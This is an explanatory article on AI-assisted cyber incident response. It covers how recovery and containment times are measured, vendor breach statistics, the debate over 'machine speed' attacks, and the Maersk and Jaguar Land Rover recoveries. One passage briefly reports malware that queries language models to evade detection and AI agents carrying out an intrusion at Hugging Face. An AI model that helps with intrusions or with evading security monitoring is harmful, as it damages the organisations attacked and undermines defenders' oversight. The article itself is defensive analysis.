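# Automated incident response with AI: recovery time as the objective, and what limits the speed of containing a cyberattack

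## The time from attack to restored operation, and how it is divided

Incident response is the work of stopping a cyberattack, removing the attacker and restoring the damaged systems. People still do most of it. Analysts read alerts, administrators disconnect machines and technicians rebuild them, often following a playbook, a prewritten list of steps for a known kind of attack. Researchers now build AI systems that choose these steps, usually with the stated goal of minimising recovery time. Companies already let some software contain attacks without human approval.

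How much time such systems can save depends on where the time goes, and the field has no agreed terms for describing this. *From Hype to ROI* (Casoria, Araldo et al., 2026) found no single standard for what a security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches for attacks and handles them, should measure. *SoK* (Biege, Brockhoff et al., 2026), a review of 105 studies of what helps or hinders incident response, treats confusing performance metrics as a possible hindrance.

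### One attack, hour by hour

A hypothetical furniture wholesaler has forty computers, a file server and a central account server that checks every password and controls what each user can open. An outside SOC monitors the company's telemetry, the logs and alerts that its machines send out.

At 02:00 on a Monday an attacker uses a bookkeeper's stolen password to log in to her computer. At 03:30 the attacker moves to the file server. Detection comes at 06:00, when the monitoring software alerts the SOC that an account on the file server is deleting backup copies. Nobody opens the alert until 06:25. An analyst then spends fifteen minutes on triage, which means checking whether the alert reflects an attack or a technician clearing disk space, and how urgent it is. At 06:40 the analyst decides that the attack is real, and at 06:50 reaches the wholesaler's administrator by phone.

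Meanwhile, the attacker has found an administrator's password on the file server. At 07:00 the attacker uses it to enter the central account server and from there starts ransomware on every machine in the building. Ransomware is software that encrypts files so that the owner will pay to get them back. At 07:10 the administrator turns off the main network switch. This stops the ransomware from spreading, which is called containment.

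The rest takes nine days. The administrator and a hired team work out which machines the attacker touched and how bad the damage is (assessment). They copy disks and logs before wiping anything, since a prosecutor or their investigators may want them (preservation of evidence). They delete the attacker's programs and cancel the stolen passwords (eviction). They require a second proof of identity for remote logins, so the same trick will not work again (hardening). Then they reinstall the machines, load the data from an offline backup and let the staff back in (restoration). At 06:00 on the ninth day after the alert, the company can take orders again.

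Responders do not always work in that order, and the steps interfere with one another. The *Ransomware Response Checklist* from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, puts isolating the affected machines first and recommends powering them down only if they cannot be disconnected. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Technical Approaches to Uncovering and Remediating Malicious Activity* (2020), a joint advisory from the authorities of five countries, explains the reason for this restraint. Starting to fix a machine before copying its data can erase what was in its memory, including some evidence of what the attacker did. However, copying the data first delays the return to operation.

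### Five intervals and one ambiguous acronym

The wholesaler's Monday contains five intervals that the security trade measures. They overlap.

| Interval | Starts | Ends | Length here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dwell time | first access, 02:00 | detection, 06:00 | 4 hours |
| Breakout time | first access, 02:00 | move to another machine, 03:30 | 1 hour 30 minutes |
| Response time | first access, 02:00 | first response action, 07:10 | 5 hours 10 minutes |
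| Time to contain | first alert, 06:00 | end of spreading, 07:10 | 1 hour 10 minutes |
| Recovery time | first response action, 07:10 | secure and working again, day nine | 8 days 22 hours 50 minutes |

Even in this example, the end of dwell time and the start of response time can be defined in different ways. *Assessing the ROI of Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2025) defines dwell time as the time from initial compromise to detection, but detection could mean the alert at 06:00 or the analyst's verdict at 06:40. Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2025), in *Incident Response Planning Using a Lightweight Large Language Model with Reduced Hallucination*, measure response time from the attack. A SOC that counts from its own first alert would report 70 minutes for the same incident.

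MTTR, the most common figure in the trade, is worse, because it stands for "mean time to" followed by an R with at least four readings. *MTBF, MTTR, MTTA, MTTF*, a guide from Atlassian, which sells incident-tracking software, lists repair, recovery, respond and resolve. Even "mean time to respond" has several definitions. Atlassian measures it from the first alert until everything works again, which for the wholesaler is nine days. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, measures the time until somebody starts working on the alert, which is 25 minutes. Casoria and colleagues, following a maturity framework that many SOCs use, measure from the identification of the incident to its hand-over to the responders, which is ten minutes.

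Other writers use MTTR for the long interval. *DrP* (2025), a paper by Meta engineers on their own company's technical incidents, defines it as mean time to resolution, measured from detection. In *Cyber Resilience in Next-Generation Networks* (2025), the R stands for recovery, also measured from detection. A vendor's promise to halve MTTR could therefore save this wholesaler five minutes or four and a half days, depending on the definition.

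Mean time to resolve is also hard to interpret because of how it is calculated. According to Atlassian, teams most often count it in business hours. The wholesaler's nine-day incident lasted 216 hours but included only seven eight-hour working days, so it would be recorded as 56 hours. The mean can also be far from the duration of any single incident. If a SOC closes 99 trivial incidents in ten minutes each and needs nine days for the hundredth, its average is about two hours and twenty minutes.

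Analyses often leave out the long later stages of an incident. When Casoria and colleagues modelled what a SOC could gain from language models, they excluded the work of carrying out containment, eradication and recovery, because it varies by site, involves teams outside the SOC and can take weeks. This is reasonable for a model of a SOC's recurring costs, but it means that the savings they calculate come from the first hour or so of an incident.

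A recovery time objective is a target that continuity planners set in advance, not a measurement of how long recovery took. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines it in a glossary entry reposted as ThreatCluster's *Recovery Time Objectives (RTOs)* as the length of time a system's components can stay in the recovery phase before the organisation's work suffers. If the wholesaler's plan allows three days without the order system, its objective is three days, and a nine-day recovery misses it by six. AI researchers who make recovery time the objective instead look for the sequence of actions that makes the actual duration as short as possible, with no threshold at which a result counts as good enough.

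### The stages in the NIST guide and in AI research

NIST (2025) announced the third revision of its incident-response guide, Special Publication 800-61, on 3 April 2025. The previous revision, from 2012, presented response as a cycle of four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity. The third revision, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), replaced that cycle with the six functions of NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework.

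Govern, Identify and Protect are the ongoing work of setting policy, knowing the risks and keeping safeguards in place, which Nelson and colleagues class as preparation. The response itself consists of Detect (finding and analysing possible attacks), Respond (acting on a detected incident) and Recover (restoring what the incident affected). Responders feed lessons back at any point instead of waiting for a final review. Nelson and colleagues say this changed because incidents have grown. In 2012 most were narrow, and responders usually finished within a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months, too long to postpone the lessons until it is over.

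Hammar and colleagues, who train a language model to plan responses, divide the work differently. Their six stages are the ones the wholesaler's team went through on and after 07:10, and their model records each as done or not done. An attack is over when all six are done. They base the stages on *D3FEND*, a catalogue of defensive techniques maintained by the American non-profit MITRE, but the match is loose. ServiceNow's *MITRE D3FEND framework* lists seven top-level categories, called tactics: Model, Harden, Detect, Isolate, Deceive, Evict and Restore.

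| Stage (Hammar and colleagues) | NIST function | D3FEND tactic |
|---|---|---|
| Containment | Respond | Isolate |
| Assessment | Detect and Respond | no direct counterpart |
| Preservation | Respond | no direct counterpart |
| Eviction | Respond (NIST's word is eradication) | Evict |
| Hardening | Respond and Recover | Harden |
| Restoration | Recover | Restore |

Assessment and preservation come from the practice of responders, who need to know the extent of an attack and keep evidence of it. The Aerospace Corporation, which reprints D3FEND's definitions, describes hardening as something defenders generally do before a system goes online, while Hammar and colleagues require it before they count an incident as closed.

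Sources also differ on where containment ends and eviction begins. MITRE's *Isolate* covers barriers that reduce an attacker's chances of gaining further access. MITRE puts locking an account, ending a session and shutting down a machine under *Evict*, though a responder in the middle of an incident would call any of these containment. Nelson and colleagues likewise list disabling breached accounts under eradication. Sometimes a single action does both jobs. Hammar and colleagues give the example of a denial-of-service attack, in which the attacker floods a service with traffic. A suitable filter both stops the flood and shuts the attacker out. Two companies could therefore take the same action at the same minute and report different times to contain.

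The omissions from the six stages matter more for speed. The stages do not cover detection, triage, notifying customers and regulators, or senior managers' decision to shut down or rebuild a critical service, all of which Nelson and colleagues include. Under Hammar and colleagues' measure, a planning system would therefore get no credit for reading the 06:00 alert at 06:01.

### What 38 minutes are worth

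If an AI system had done the wholesaler's triage in two minutes, from 06:00 to 06:02, instead of the forty minutes people took, it would have saved 38 minutes. The whole incident lasted nine days, or 12,960 minutes, from first alert to reopening, so the saving would have shortened it by about 0.3%. Recovery time measured from the first response action would not have changed, because triage comes before that action.

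That sum leaves out the attacker's progress. The administrator's phone call and the trip to the switch still take half an hour, so containment now comes at 06:32 instead of 07:10. In the original version, the attacker enters the central account server at 07:00, ten minutes before containment. In the faster version, the network has already been down for 28 minutes by then, so the damage stays at the bookkeeper's computer and the file server, and the nine-day rebuild may not be necessary.

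One server makes so much difference because of how company networks handle identity. In networks built on Microsoft's software, the central account server is a domain controller, and one special account on it signs the electronic tickets that let users open things. An attacker who controls that account can forge tickets. If responders suspect this has happened, the five-nation advisory tells them to reset the passwords of all local accounts and to reset the ticket-signing account twice, because the system remembers that account's last two passwords. They should let the first change reach the other servers before making the second. If the attacker has copied the account database, every user needs a new password. Nelson and colleagues add that responders may need to replace the hardware of the compromised machines if the attacker is highly skilled and some of the methods used remain unknown.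 Having a computer read alerts quickly does little to shorten this work.

A fast early response matters mainly because it limits the damage to be repaired afterwards. Hammar and colleagues make the same point about ransomware, where a few minutes' delay may be enough for the malware to encrypt systems or spread across the network.

But faster triage changes the outcome only if the attacker's decisive step falls between 06:32 and 07:10. Both versions would end in the long rebuild if the attacker had reached the account server at 05:00, and in a small repair if the attacker had needed until noon. An alert 38 minutes earlier would have helped as much as the fast triage, even with the same slow responders. Finding out how often the decisive step falls inside such a window requires data on how quickly attackers move.

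### Why the evidence is incomplete

Two minutes is a short time to decide whether an attack is real. An indicator of compromise, such as an alert, a log line or an unfamiliar file, only suggests that something has happened. According to *A Unified Framework for Human AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (2025), as many as 80% of the alerts a SOC receives are false alarms, which come from badly configured detection rules and poor models.

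A rough calculation shows when it is worth acting on every alert. Suppose software isolates the file server at every alert like the one at 06:00, and the company loses an hour to each false alarm. If 80% of alerts are false, there are four false alarms for each real attack, so four lost hours. Suppose also that the small repair takes two days and the rebuild takes nine, so a well-timed isolation saves seven days, or 168 hours. The net result depends on how often the timing is decisive, which few companies know. If it is decisive in one real attack out of ten, the average saving is nearly 17 hours per attack, well above the four hours lost. If it is decisive in one out of fifty, the average saving is a little over three hours, which is less than the time lost to false alarms.

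The opposite error, missing a real attack, often happens because the attacker logs in with a stolen password. Casoria and colleagues cite figures from the security company CrowdStrike for 2024, in which 79% of detected intrusions involved no malware. The attackers used stolen credentials and typed their commands by hand, so a scanner that looks for known malicious files would find nothing. The wholesaler's logs show a bookkeeper logging in at 02:00 with the right password. The five-nation advisory recommends looking for logins at unusual times or from unfamiliar addresses, but bookkeepers also work late at the end of the quarter.

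If a company never collected the relevant logs, or deleted them too soon, responders may be unable to establish key parts of what happened. The advisory recommends keeping logs for at least a year. If the wholesaler keeps them for only thirty days and the thief took the password two months ago, neither a human analyst nor an AI can find out from the logs how the thief got it.

Responders must also estimate an incident's magnitude, including how far the attacker has got, which Nelson and colleagues call one of the most challenging parts of the work. They tell responders to look for signs of the attacker on machines that nobody yet suspects, because a superficial search can leave the attack running elsewhere indefinitely. They also note that the signs may be more obvious later in an attack, but by then the impact may be much larger.

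Acting early carries its own risk when the attacker holds more than one machine. The five-nation advisory lists several natural reactions as common mistakes. Responders who block the attacker's internet addresses lose sight of the attacker, who can easily set up new ones. Responders who reset one stolen password should expect the attacker to have others or to create new accounts. Any of these moves can also alert the attacker, who may then hide or set off the ransomware at once. The advisory is six years old, and CISA (2020) now keeps its announcement of it in an archive of possibly outdated material. But CISA's *Ransomware Response* raises the same concern and tells victims to isolate machines in a coordinated way and to arrange it by phone, since attackers may be reading the company's messages and may spread further to keep their access.

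However, Nelson and colleagues warn that deliberately delaying containment to watch an attacker can be dangerous, because the attacker may use the time to gain more access. When secrecy matters, the advisory's middle course is to quietly reduce the privileges of the affected accounts rather than lock them. This can be enough only if responders have found all the affected accounts.

At 06:02 the wholesaler's analyst, or the software in the analyst's place, knows only about the file server. Isolating just that machine would warn the attacker, who would still be on the bookkeeper's computer, possibly with the administrator's password, while nobody watched the account server. Turning off the whole network would close every route, including undiscovered ones, but it would also send forty people home based on two minutes of checking.

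## What breach statistics say about attackers' and defenders' speed

How often triaging 38 minutes faster would change the outcome of a real attack depends on the time between the first alert and the attacker's decisive step. The main published surveys instead measure time from the attacker's first access or from the victim's discovery of the breach.

Four companies publish the most widely quoted figures, and all four sell products or services to combat the problem they measure. CrowdStrike (2026), which sells software that watches computers for intruders, measures how fast criminals spread. Mandiant (2026), the part of Google Cloud that investigates break-ins for paying clients, measures how long intruders go unnoticed. Unit 42, the response team of Palo Alto Networks, measures how fast intruders steal data, and its figures appear in SecurityBrief UK's *AI-fuelled cyber attacks now steal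 data in 72 minutes* (2026) and FIR Risk's *72 Minutes*. IBM, which sells security software and consulting, sponsors a yearly survey of breached organisations by the Ponemon Institute, a research organisation. SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) gives the newest results.

| Publisher | Interval | Newest figure | Statistic | Incidents counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike | first access to another machine | 29 minutes | mean | criminal intrusions, 2025 |
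| Unit 42, in FIR Risk | first access to data theft | 72 minutes | fastest quarter of attacks | drawn from over 750 major incidents |
| Mandiant | first access to detection | 14 days | median | Mandiant's own investigations, 2025 |
| IBM, in SecureWorld | breach to identification | 183 days | mean | 602 breached organisations |
| IBM, in SecureWorld | identification to containment | 64 days | mean | the same 602 |

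### How quickly criminals move

The 29-minute average breakout time covers only intrusions in which the attacker moved to another machine. It excludes intruders who stayed on one computer or whom defenders caught there. The fastest breakout took 27 seconds, but breakout times have no upper limit, so a few slow intrusions have probably raised the mean, and the typical breakout may well have taken less than 29 minutes.

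CrowdStrike describes the change from 2024 as a 65% increase in speed. That implies an average of about 48 minutes in 2024, so the average time fell by about 40%.

At the average speed, the wholesaler's attacker would have reached the file server at 02:29 instead of 03:30. The first alert came at 06:00, after both times, so a faster response to it could not have prevented that move.

Unit 42's figure of 72 minutes describes the fastest 25% of attacks, according to FIR Risk, so most thefts took longer. SecurityBrief UK attributes it to "the fastest intrusions", and its headline omits even that qualification. The equivalent figure used to be 285 minutes. FIR Risk labels the two numbers "Before AI" and "With AI", but the drop alone cannot show that AI caused it, because attackers may also have chosen easier targets or bought better tools.

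Kutscher (2026) reports in *M-Trends 2026*, Mandiant's yearly summary of its investigations, that criminals now specialise. One group breaks in and hands its access to another, which steals data or installs ransomware. The median time between the break-in and the hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Kutscher explains that the first group increasingly installs the second group's tools during the initial infection, so the drop has little to do with faster hacking.

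Defenders used to have most of a working day between an alert about routine malware and the arrival of a dangerous attacker, but now they may have no time. Kutscher therefore advises treating such alerts as high priority. The drawback is more false alarms for a team that may already find four out of five alerts to be false.

### How long intruders go unnoticed

Mandiant's median dwell time rose from 11 days to 14 in 2025. Kutscher thinks attackers have probably become better at evading defences. Mandiant also points to its mix of cases, which included enough long, hard-to-see intrusions that year to raise the median. The median was 122 days for espionage and for North Koreans who take remote IT jobs under false identities. A larger share of espionage victims among Mandiant's clients would therefore raise the overall median even if no group of attackers had become harder to catch.

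The sample is also biased because a company that catches an intruder within the hour has little reason to hire Mandiant, so quick detections are probably missing from the figures. At the other extreme, Kutscher reports that some intruders hide on network equipment for nearly 400 days, while many companies delete their logs after 90 days.

IBM's times are much longer because its *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* counts any event that puts confidential records at risk as a breach. Criminals or malicious insiders caused 51% of the breaches in the report, human error 26% and IT failure 23%. If an employee leaves a customer database open to the internet, months may pass before anyone notices, even without an attacker moving from machine to machine. The report also covered only breaches of 2,960 to 113,620 records.

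Ponemon collected the data through 3,470 interviews with people who knew about the breaches. IBM states that the sample is not statistical, so margins of error do not apply, and that it probably leans towards organisations with more mature security programmes.

The time to contain a breach in IBM's reports has changed little since 2017. It was 66 days in 2017, 75 in 2021 and 60 in 2025, and is now 64. Meanwhile, many organisations have bought automation. IBM's *One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled* (2026) reports that more than half use AI agents to detect and contain threats.

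In the 2025 edition of IBM's report, organisations that used security AI and automation extensively took 204 days to identify and contain a breach, against 284 days for those that used none. Identification accounted for 59 of the 80 days' difference and containment for 21. If the tools caused the difference, most of the time they saved came before any response had begun.

But IBM did not assign the tools at random. Companies that can afford extensive automation can usually also afford more analysts, better logs and tested backups, and IBM acknowledges that its analysis left out some organisational characteristics. The 80 days are therefore an upper estimate of the software's effect, unless the companies that bought it also faced harder breaches.

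### Two figures that research papers take from IBM

Researchers who build automated planners cite IBM's data breach reports to show how slow manual response is. Hammar and colleagues cite the 2024 edition for their statement that organisations take an average of 73 days to respond and recover, but the containment figure in that edition is 64 days. The 73-day figure appears in the 2019, 2020 and 2023 editions.

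IBM's definitions only partly support the phrase "respond and recover". IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2023* defines mean time to contain as the time required to resolve a breach after identifying it. "Resolve" could include recovery, and IBM has also described its combined identify-and-contain interval as including the restoration of services. The 2025 edition, however, treats recovery as work that can continue after containment, and covers it in a separate question. Under the 2025 definition, 73 days is a containment time, and recovery takes longer.

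The other figure comes from *In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response* (Gao, Hammar and Li, 2026), which cites IBM's 2025 edition for the claim that more than 60% of surveyed organisations take over 100 days to recover. IBM reports that 76% of the organisations that had fully recovered needed more than 100 days. But only 35% of the sample had fully recovered, so these slow recoveries make up about 27% of all surveyed organisations.

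The remaining 65% were still recovering, and the published table of durations omits them. The true share taking more than 100 days could be anywhere from 27%, if none of them pass that mark, to about 92%, if all of them do. "More than 60%" is a plausible guess within that range, but IBM did not measure it.

IBM's definition of recovery is also broader than the one used for the planners. IBM counts an organisation as recovered when its affected operations are back to normal, it has met obligations such as fines, its customers and employees trust it again, and it has new safeguards against a repeat. A planner that picks the right machines to isolate and rebuild can restore operations sooner, but it has little influence on a regulator's timetable.

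### How one long recovery moves the mean

Unfinished recoveries can distort comparisons between years as well as the results of a single survey. MC Press Online's *Escalating Data Breach Disruption Pushes Costs to New Highs* (2024) reports that only 12% of organisations in IBM's 2024 edition had fully recovered. The share nearly tripled a year later. A table of completed recoveries therefore covers a different part of the sample each year, and the worst cases are the most likely to be missing.

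Suppose a company has ten security incidents in a year and then buys a tool that halves the length of every incident. The following year, it has nine ordinary incidents and one ransomware attack that takes 40 days to repair instead of the 80 it would have taken without the tool.

| Year | Length of each incident in days | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tool | 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 7 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
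| With the tool | 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1, 1, 1.5, 1.5, 2, 2.5, 40 | 5.15 | 1.25 |
| With the tool, ransomware repair unfinished | 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1, 1, 1.5, 1.5, 2, 2.5 | 1.28 | 1.0 |

The mean rose by 72% even though the tool worked every time. If the company writes its annual report before the ransomware repair is over, the mean for the same year appears to improve by 57%. The median halves, which correctly reflects the improvement here. But it would still be 1.25 days if the ransomware repair had taken 400 days, a delay that could ruin the company.

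In *Incident Metrics in SRE*, a 2021 Google report, Davidovič used real data on technical failures, not attacks, to test whether mean time to repair reflects improvement. SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the work of keeping large online services running. Davidovič repeatedly simulated sets of incidents in which an improvement always shortened the repairs, and checked whether the mean also fell. According to Blameless, a maker of incident-management software that quotes the report, the mean rose in 38% of the simulations for one company, 40% for another and 20% for a third.

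The number of incidents explains much of the difference between the companies. According to conference slides from USENIX, an association of systems engineers, the three had 173, 103 and 609 incidents respectively in 2019. The company with the most incidents had the most reliable mean, but even that mean indicated the wrong direction one time in five.

A rough calculation gives similar results. If a company has 100 incidents a year, and the standard deviation (a measure of spread) of their durations is twice the mean, as is common when a few incidents last very long, then the yearly mean has a typical random error of 200% divided by the square root of 100, or 20%. Suppose the company buys a tool that shortens every incident by 10%. Because the means for the years before and after the purchase both have random error, the second will look worse than the first about 35% of the time, by the usual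 bell-curve approximation. To reduce this to 5%, the company would need about 2,000 incidents a year.

Few companies have close to 2,000 serious attacks to average. In the talk *Incident Management Metrics That Matter*, de Vesine and Luck, two engineers at the monitoring company Datadog, argue that mean recovery time leads to false conclusions about rare events and creates perverse incentives. A team judged by its mean recovery time can improve it by recording many trivial incidents.

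Drawing on his experience with cybersecurity incidents, Benninghoff (2025) argues in *Measuring Incident Duration* that critics are mistaken to want duration data dropped altogether. He uses simulation to find how many incidents are enough to detect a change reliably. This seems better than dropping the data. Judging by the simulations, a few dozen incidents are too few to establish a trend, but a large pool can still support a comparison if the mix of incidents stays the same.

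Even IBM's sample of 600 organisations is small for comparing mean containment times between years. If the standard deviation of those times equalled the mean, the difference between two yearly means would have a standard error of about three and a half days. The rise from 60 days to 64 is barely larger than that, and the calculation generously assumes a random sample.

### The dispute over "machine speed"

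Security vendors often say that AI lets attackers work at "machine speed", meaning as fast as software runs, with little waiting for a person. IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) states that the most advanced models can cut attack timelines from weeks to hours, and recommends AI and automation as a defence. However, the underlying survey measures what breaches cost and how long defenders take. IBM supports the claim of faster attacks mainly with a 12% rise in average breach cost, which could have many causes.

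IBM also reports that one in four malicious breaches was AI-enabled. Most of these involved malware made with AI or deepfake impersonation, which uses a faked voice or face to fool an employee. A deepfake may help an attacker obtain the first password, but it does not help the attacker move through the network faster.

The vendors' best evidence is the intervals they measured. The mean breakout time in CrowdStrike's data fell by about 40% in one year, and the time to data theft in Unit 42's data fell by three quarters. SecurityBrief US's *AI-fuelled cyber attacks hit in minutes, warns CrowdStrike* (2026) describes an intrusion in which data theft began within four minutes of the first access. FIR Risk reports that AI-assisted simulations reached data theft in 25 minutes, which shows what AI can do in a test but not how often criminals use it.

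In *Machine Speed is a lie* (MalwareTech, 2026), Marcus Hutchins, the security researcher who stopped the WannaCry ransomware worm in 2017, rejects the claims that AI has brought attackers to machine speed and that only AI can stop them. Worms, which are programs that copy themselves from computer to computer without human help, have been spreading for decades. The Morris worm of 1988 infected a tenth of the internet in under 24 hours. In 2003, the number of machines infected with SQL Slammer doubled every 8.5 seconds, and the worm reached almost every vulnerable system in under ten minutes.

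Language models are slow compared with a worm like WannaCry, which Hutchins estimates could infect hundreds of systems in the time ChatGPT needs to answer "hello". He says most criminals want something cheap that works, and can already buy it as a service from other criminals. He also thinks news coverage exaggerates the trend toward AI-powered attacks. The press spent weeks covering PromptLock as "the first AI-powered ransomware", but it was a university research project that nobody had used in an attack.

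Hutchins bases his claim about what most criminals do on more than ten years of studying their infrastructure, not on a count. Kutscher's account of Mandiant's cases partly supports it. Mandiant does not regard 2025 as the year in which breaches resulted directly from AI, and attributes the vast majority of successful intrusions to basic human and systemic failures. But Mandiant also found malware that tries to avoid detection by querying language models while it runs. By the time Hutchins wrote in September 2026, AI agents had carried out an intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

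The comparison with worms has a weakness too. SQL Slammer and WannaCry did the same thing on every machine, so closing one hole stopped them there. The wholesaler's attacker found a password on the file server and worked out that it opened the account server. Unlike a worm with a fixed method, a language model that reads files and tries what it finds could do this, more slowly than Slammer but perhaps much faster than a person at a keyboard. CrowdStrike's 29-minute breakout time is the more useful comparison for such an attacker, but none of these surveys compares breakout times with and without AI.

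Hutchins concludes from the history of worms that defences set up in advance can stop even the fastest attack, and that none of them require AI. The speed of Slammer supports the first point, since nobody can triage an alert in 8.5 seconds. The evidence from WannaCry is more mixed, because a response during the attack was also very effective. Hutchins estimates that WannaCry spread to between 3 and 16 million computers but encrypted only a couple of hundred thousand, because somebody activated its kill switch, a built-in way to turn off the encryption.

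Prevention also depends on knowing which flaws to close. Kutscher puts the mean time to exploit a software flaw at minus seven days, meaning that on average attackers use it a week before the manufacturer releases a fix. A few flaws that attackers exploited in secret for months could produce such a mean on their own. But the first victims of those flaws have no patch to install, so they have to rely on barriers that work against unknown methods, such as keeping the account server unreachable from a bookkeeper's computer, or on noticing the intruder in time.

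## Two recoveries that took days and weeks: Maersk in 2017 and Jaguar Land Rover in 2025

In June 2017 a worm destroyed most of the computer systems of the Danish shipping company Maersk. Its chairman says staff rebuilt everything in ten days. At the end of August 2025 the British car maker Jaguar Land Rover (JLR) shut down its systems during an attack, and it built no cars for about five weeks. In both cases, most of the time went on work that comes long after the first alert.

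### Maersk: three PCs a minute

On 27 June 2017 malware called NotPetya blacked out screens at Maersk. It was a variant of a known ransomware program, but CIO Dive classes it as a wiper, which destroys data instead of holding it for payment. Deloitte, a consulting firm that worked on the repair, reports in *Delivering sustainable transformation in the wake of A.P. Moller Maersk’s global cyber attack* that NotPetya spread to ports, offices and ships in more than 120 countries and infected over 60,000 PCs.

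Choosing the response was then easy, because Maersk had to reinstall everything. Jim Hagemann Snabe, the chairman, described the work on a World Economic Forum panel in Davos the following January. According to ITPro's *Maersk rebuilt hefty IT infrastructure a mere 10 days after NotPetya attack*, he said staff installed 4,000 servers, 45,000 PCs and 2,500 applications in ten days, which is about three PCs a minute, day and night. Snabe thought a job of this size would normally take at least six months.

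SecurityWeek and Security Affairs' *Maersk chair revealed its company reinstalled 45,000 PCs and 4,000 Servers* give the same numbers, but both took them from the same panel, so they are not independent confirmation of the ten days. Deloitte says that rebuilding the "entire technology estate" took five weeks. Both figures can be right if they measure different endpoints, with the ten days covering the machines that Maersk needed to run its business and the five weeks covering the rest. Deloitte's count of infected PCs is 15,000 higher than Snabe's count of reinstalled ones, which fits that explanation.

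Maersk recovered quickly in large part because it had extra people. Infosecurity Magazine's *#Infosec2025* reports a talk by Banks, Maersk's former head of information security, who said 10,000 people from Deloitte and IBM joined his team of 2,000. Deloitte counts only a little over 130 of its staff, so either IBM sent almost all of the 10,000 or Banks and Deloitte counted differently. Maersk also trained sales and support staff to set up PCs from a new, clean build, which freed the technicians for harder work. Some companies that NotPetya had missed lent Banks their cloud engineers. He thinks outside help came because Maersk was open about the attack.

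Meanwhile, Maersk's staff coordinated shipping by hand. Snabe said volume fell by only 20% during the ten days, although the company was working essentially without IT. Maersk expected losses of $200 million to $300 million, according to Security Affairs.

### One surviving copy of the account directory

The reinstalled machines were of little use until Maersk could establish who was allowed to log in to them. Like the wholesaler, Maersk kept that information on domain controllers, in a database called Active Directory. A large company runs many of these servers, which constantly copy changes to one another, so the accounts survive if one office burns down. But a worm that can reach all the servers can wipe every copy.

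Banks said his team found one full, undamaged copy in Lagos. A local administrator removed the hard drive, and Maersk's corporate jet collected him and the drive. Banks called it the "yeast to rebuild the network". Business Knowledge's *Maersk's NotPetya Meltdown*, a newsletter, places the surviving server in Ghana. The drive could have passed through both countries, but Banks led the recovery, so he is the better source for where the jet picked it up.

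Without that drive, Maersk would have had to recreate its accounts, groups and permissions from whatever other records it had. The rest of the recovery depended on restoring this shared identity system, and the next limit on speed was the number of machines. A program with an up-to-date list of domain controllers could have identified within seconds which ones had been offline during the attack, provided the worm had not wiped the list too. Software could not have shortened the flight, but an offline copy of the identity data stored near the rebuild team would have made both the search and the flight unnecessary.

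### Jaguar Land Rover, day by day

Computer Weekly's *Jaguar Land Rover admits data has been compromised in cyber attack* dates the attack to 31 August 2025. The Star's *A US$2.5bil whodunit* (2026), a reprint of a *New York Times* investigation, reports that investigators now believe Russian hackers were behind it. According to InternetUA's *Найдорожча кібератака в історії Британії* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the same investigation, the hackers got in months earlier through flaws in outdated software and waited until just before new models launched. The *New York Times* relied on people familiar with the inquiry, and Ashish Shrestha, JLR's security chief at the time, has not confirmed who the attackers were.

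| Date in 2025 | Days since 31 August | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 2 September | 2 | JLR announces that it has shut down its systems |
| 10 September | 10 | JLR says that the attack affected some data |
| 16 September | 16 | JLR extends the production stop to 24 September |
| 23 September | 23 | JLR extends the stop to 1 October |
| 25 September | 25 | invoicing, parts logistics and vehicle sales finance restart |
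| 6 October | 36 | staff run tests at the engine plant |
| 8 October | 38 | engine and battery plants restart |
| 9 October | 39 | Range Rover lines at Solihull begin to restart |
| 13 October | 43 | planned restart of the other Solihull lines |

Muncaster (2026) reports in *Russian Hackers Accused of Destructive Attack on Jaguar Land Rover* that the attackers contacted JLR within the first 24 hours and told Shrestha not to involve the police. JLR called in British and American agencies and two security companies anyway. The attackers had used ransomware but apparently never demanded a ransom, which is one reason some experts suspect sabotage.

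### A shutdown that contains the attack and causes the outage

JLR's *Statement on Cyber Incident* (2025), the first of several under that title, described the company's response as "proactively shutting down our systems". A protective shutdown stops an attack by cutting machines off, as the wholesaler's administrator did by turning off the network switch. But those machines also order parts, pay suppliers and register cars, so the shutdown stops the business too.

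JLR's outage therefore had two causes, and outsiders cannot tell how much each contributed. The Cyber Monitoring Centre (2025), a British non-profit that estimates the cost of cyberattacks, noted that fewer technical details than usual had emerged. It could not establish whether the attackers had reached the computers that control factory machinery. It thought the shutdown suggested at least a significant risk of this, but that the restart in early October suggested any damage to those computers was limited.

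The Centre estimates that each week without production cost JLR's British factories £108 million in lost profit and fixed costs, or about £15 million a day. These figures allow a rough estimate of how much evidence would justify a shutdown. If a shutdown over a false alarm took two days to reverse, it would cost about £31 million. If letting a real attack run stopped the factories for ten weeks instead of five, the extra cost would be £540 million. Under these assumptions, shutting down has the lower expected cost whenever the probability of a real attack exceeds about 5%.

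With stakes like these, a person or a program should shut systems down long before the evidence is conclusive. The assumption of five extra weeks is the weak point, because the true number depends on how far the attacker has got, which is what responders know least about in the first hour. A program would also need permission to stop every factory a company owns, and few managers would grant it.

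JLR had shut down within two days of the start of the attack. A faster decision might have saved many machines if the ransomware was still spreading then, but almost none if the attackers had already used their months of access to prepare every target.

### Deciding that the attacker has gone

After the shutdown, JLR needed to know when it was safe to turn the systems back on. On 16 September JLR said it had extended the stop because its forensic investigation was continuing and it needed to plan the stages of the restart. A week later it was still investigating and building the timeline for the restart. Shrestha told Muncaster that his team took its time to make sure the attackers could not mount a follow-on attack.

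Suppose restarting too early leads to a second stop of five weeks, or 35 days. Waiting one more day loses one day of production, so it is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of a repeat by more than one in 35, or about three percentage points. The value of a day's production cancels out, so the same threshold applies to a small company. Early in an investigation, when responders are still finding compromised machines, a day's work can easily reduce the risk by that much. Later, when another day no longer reduces the risk that much, the company should restart even though some risk remains.

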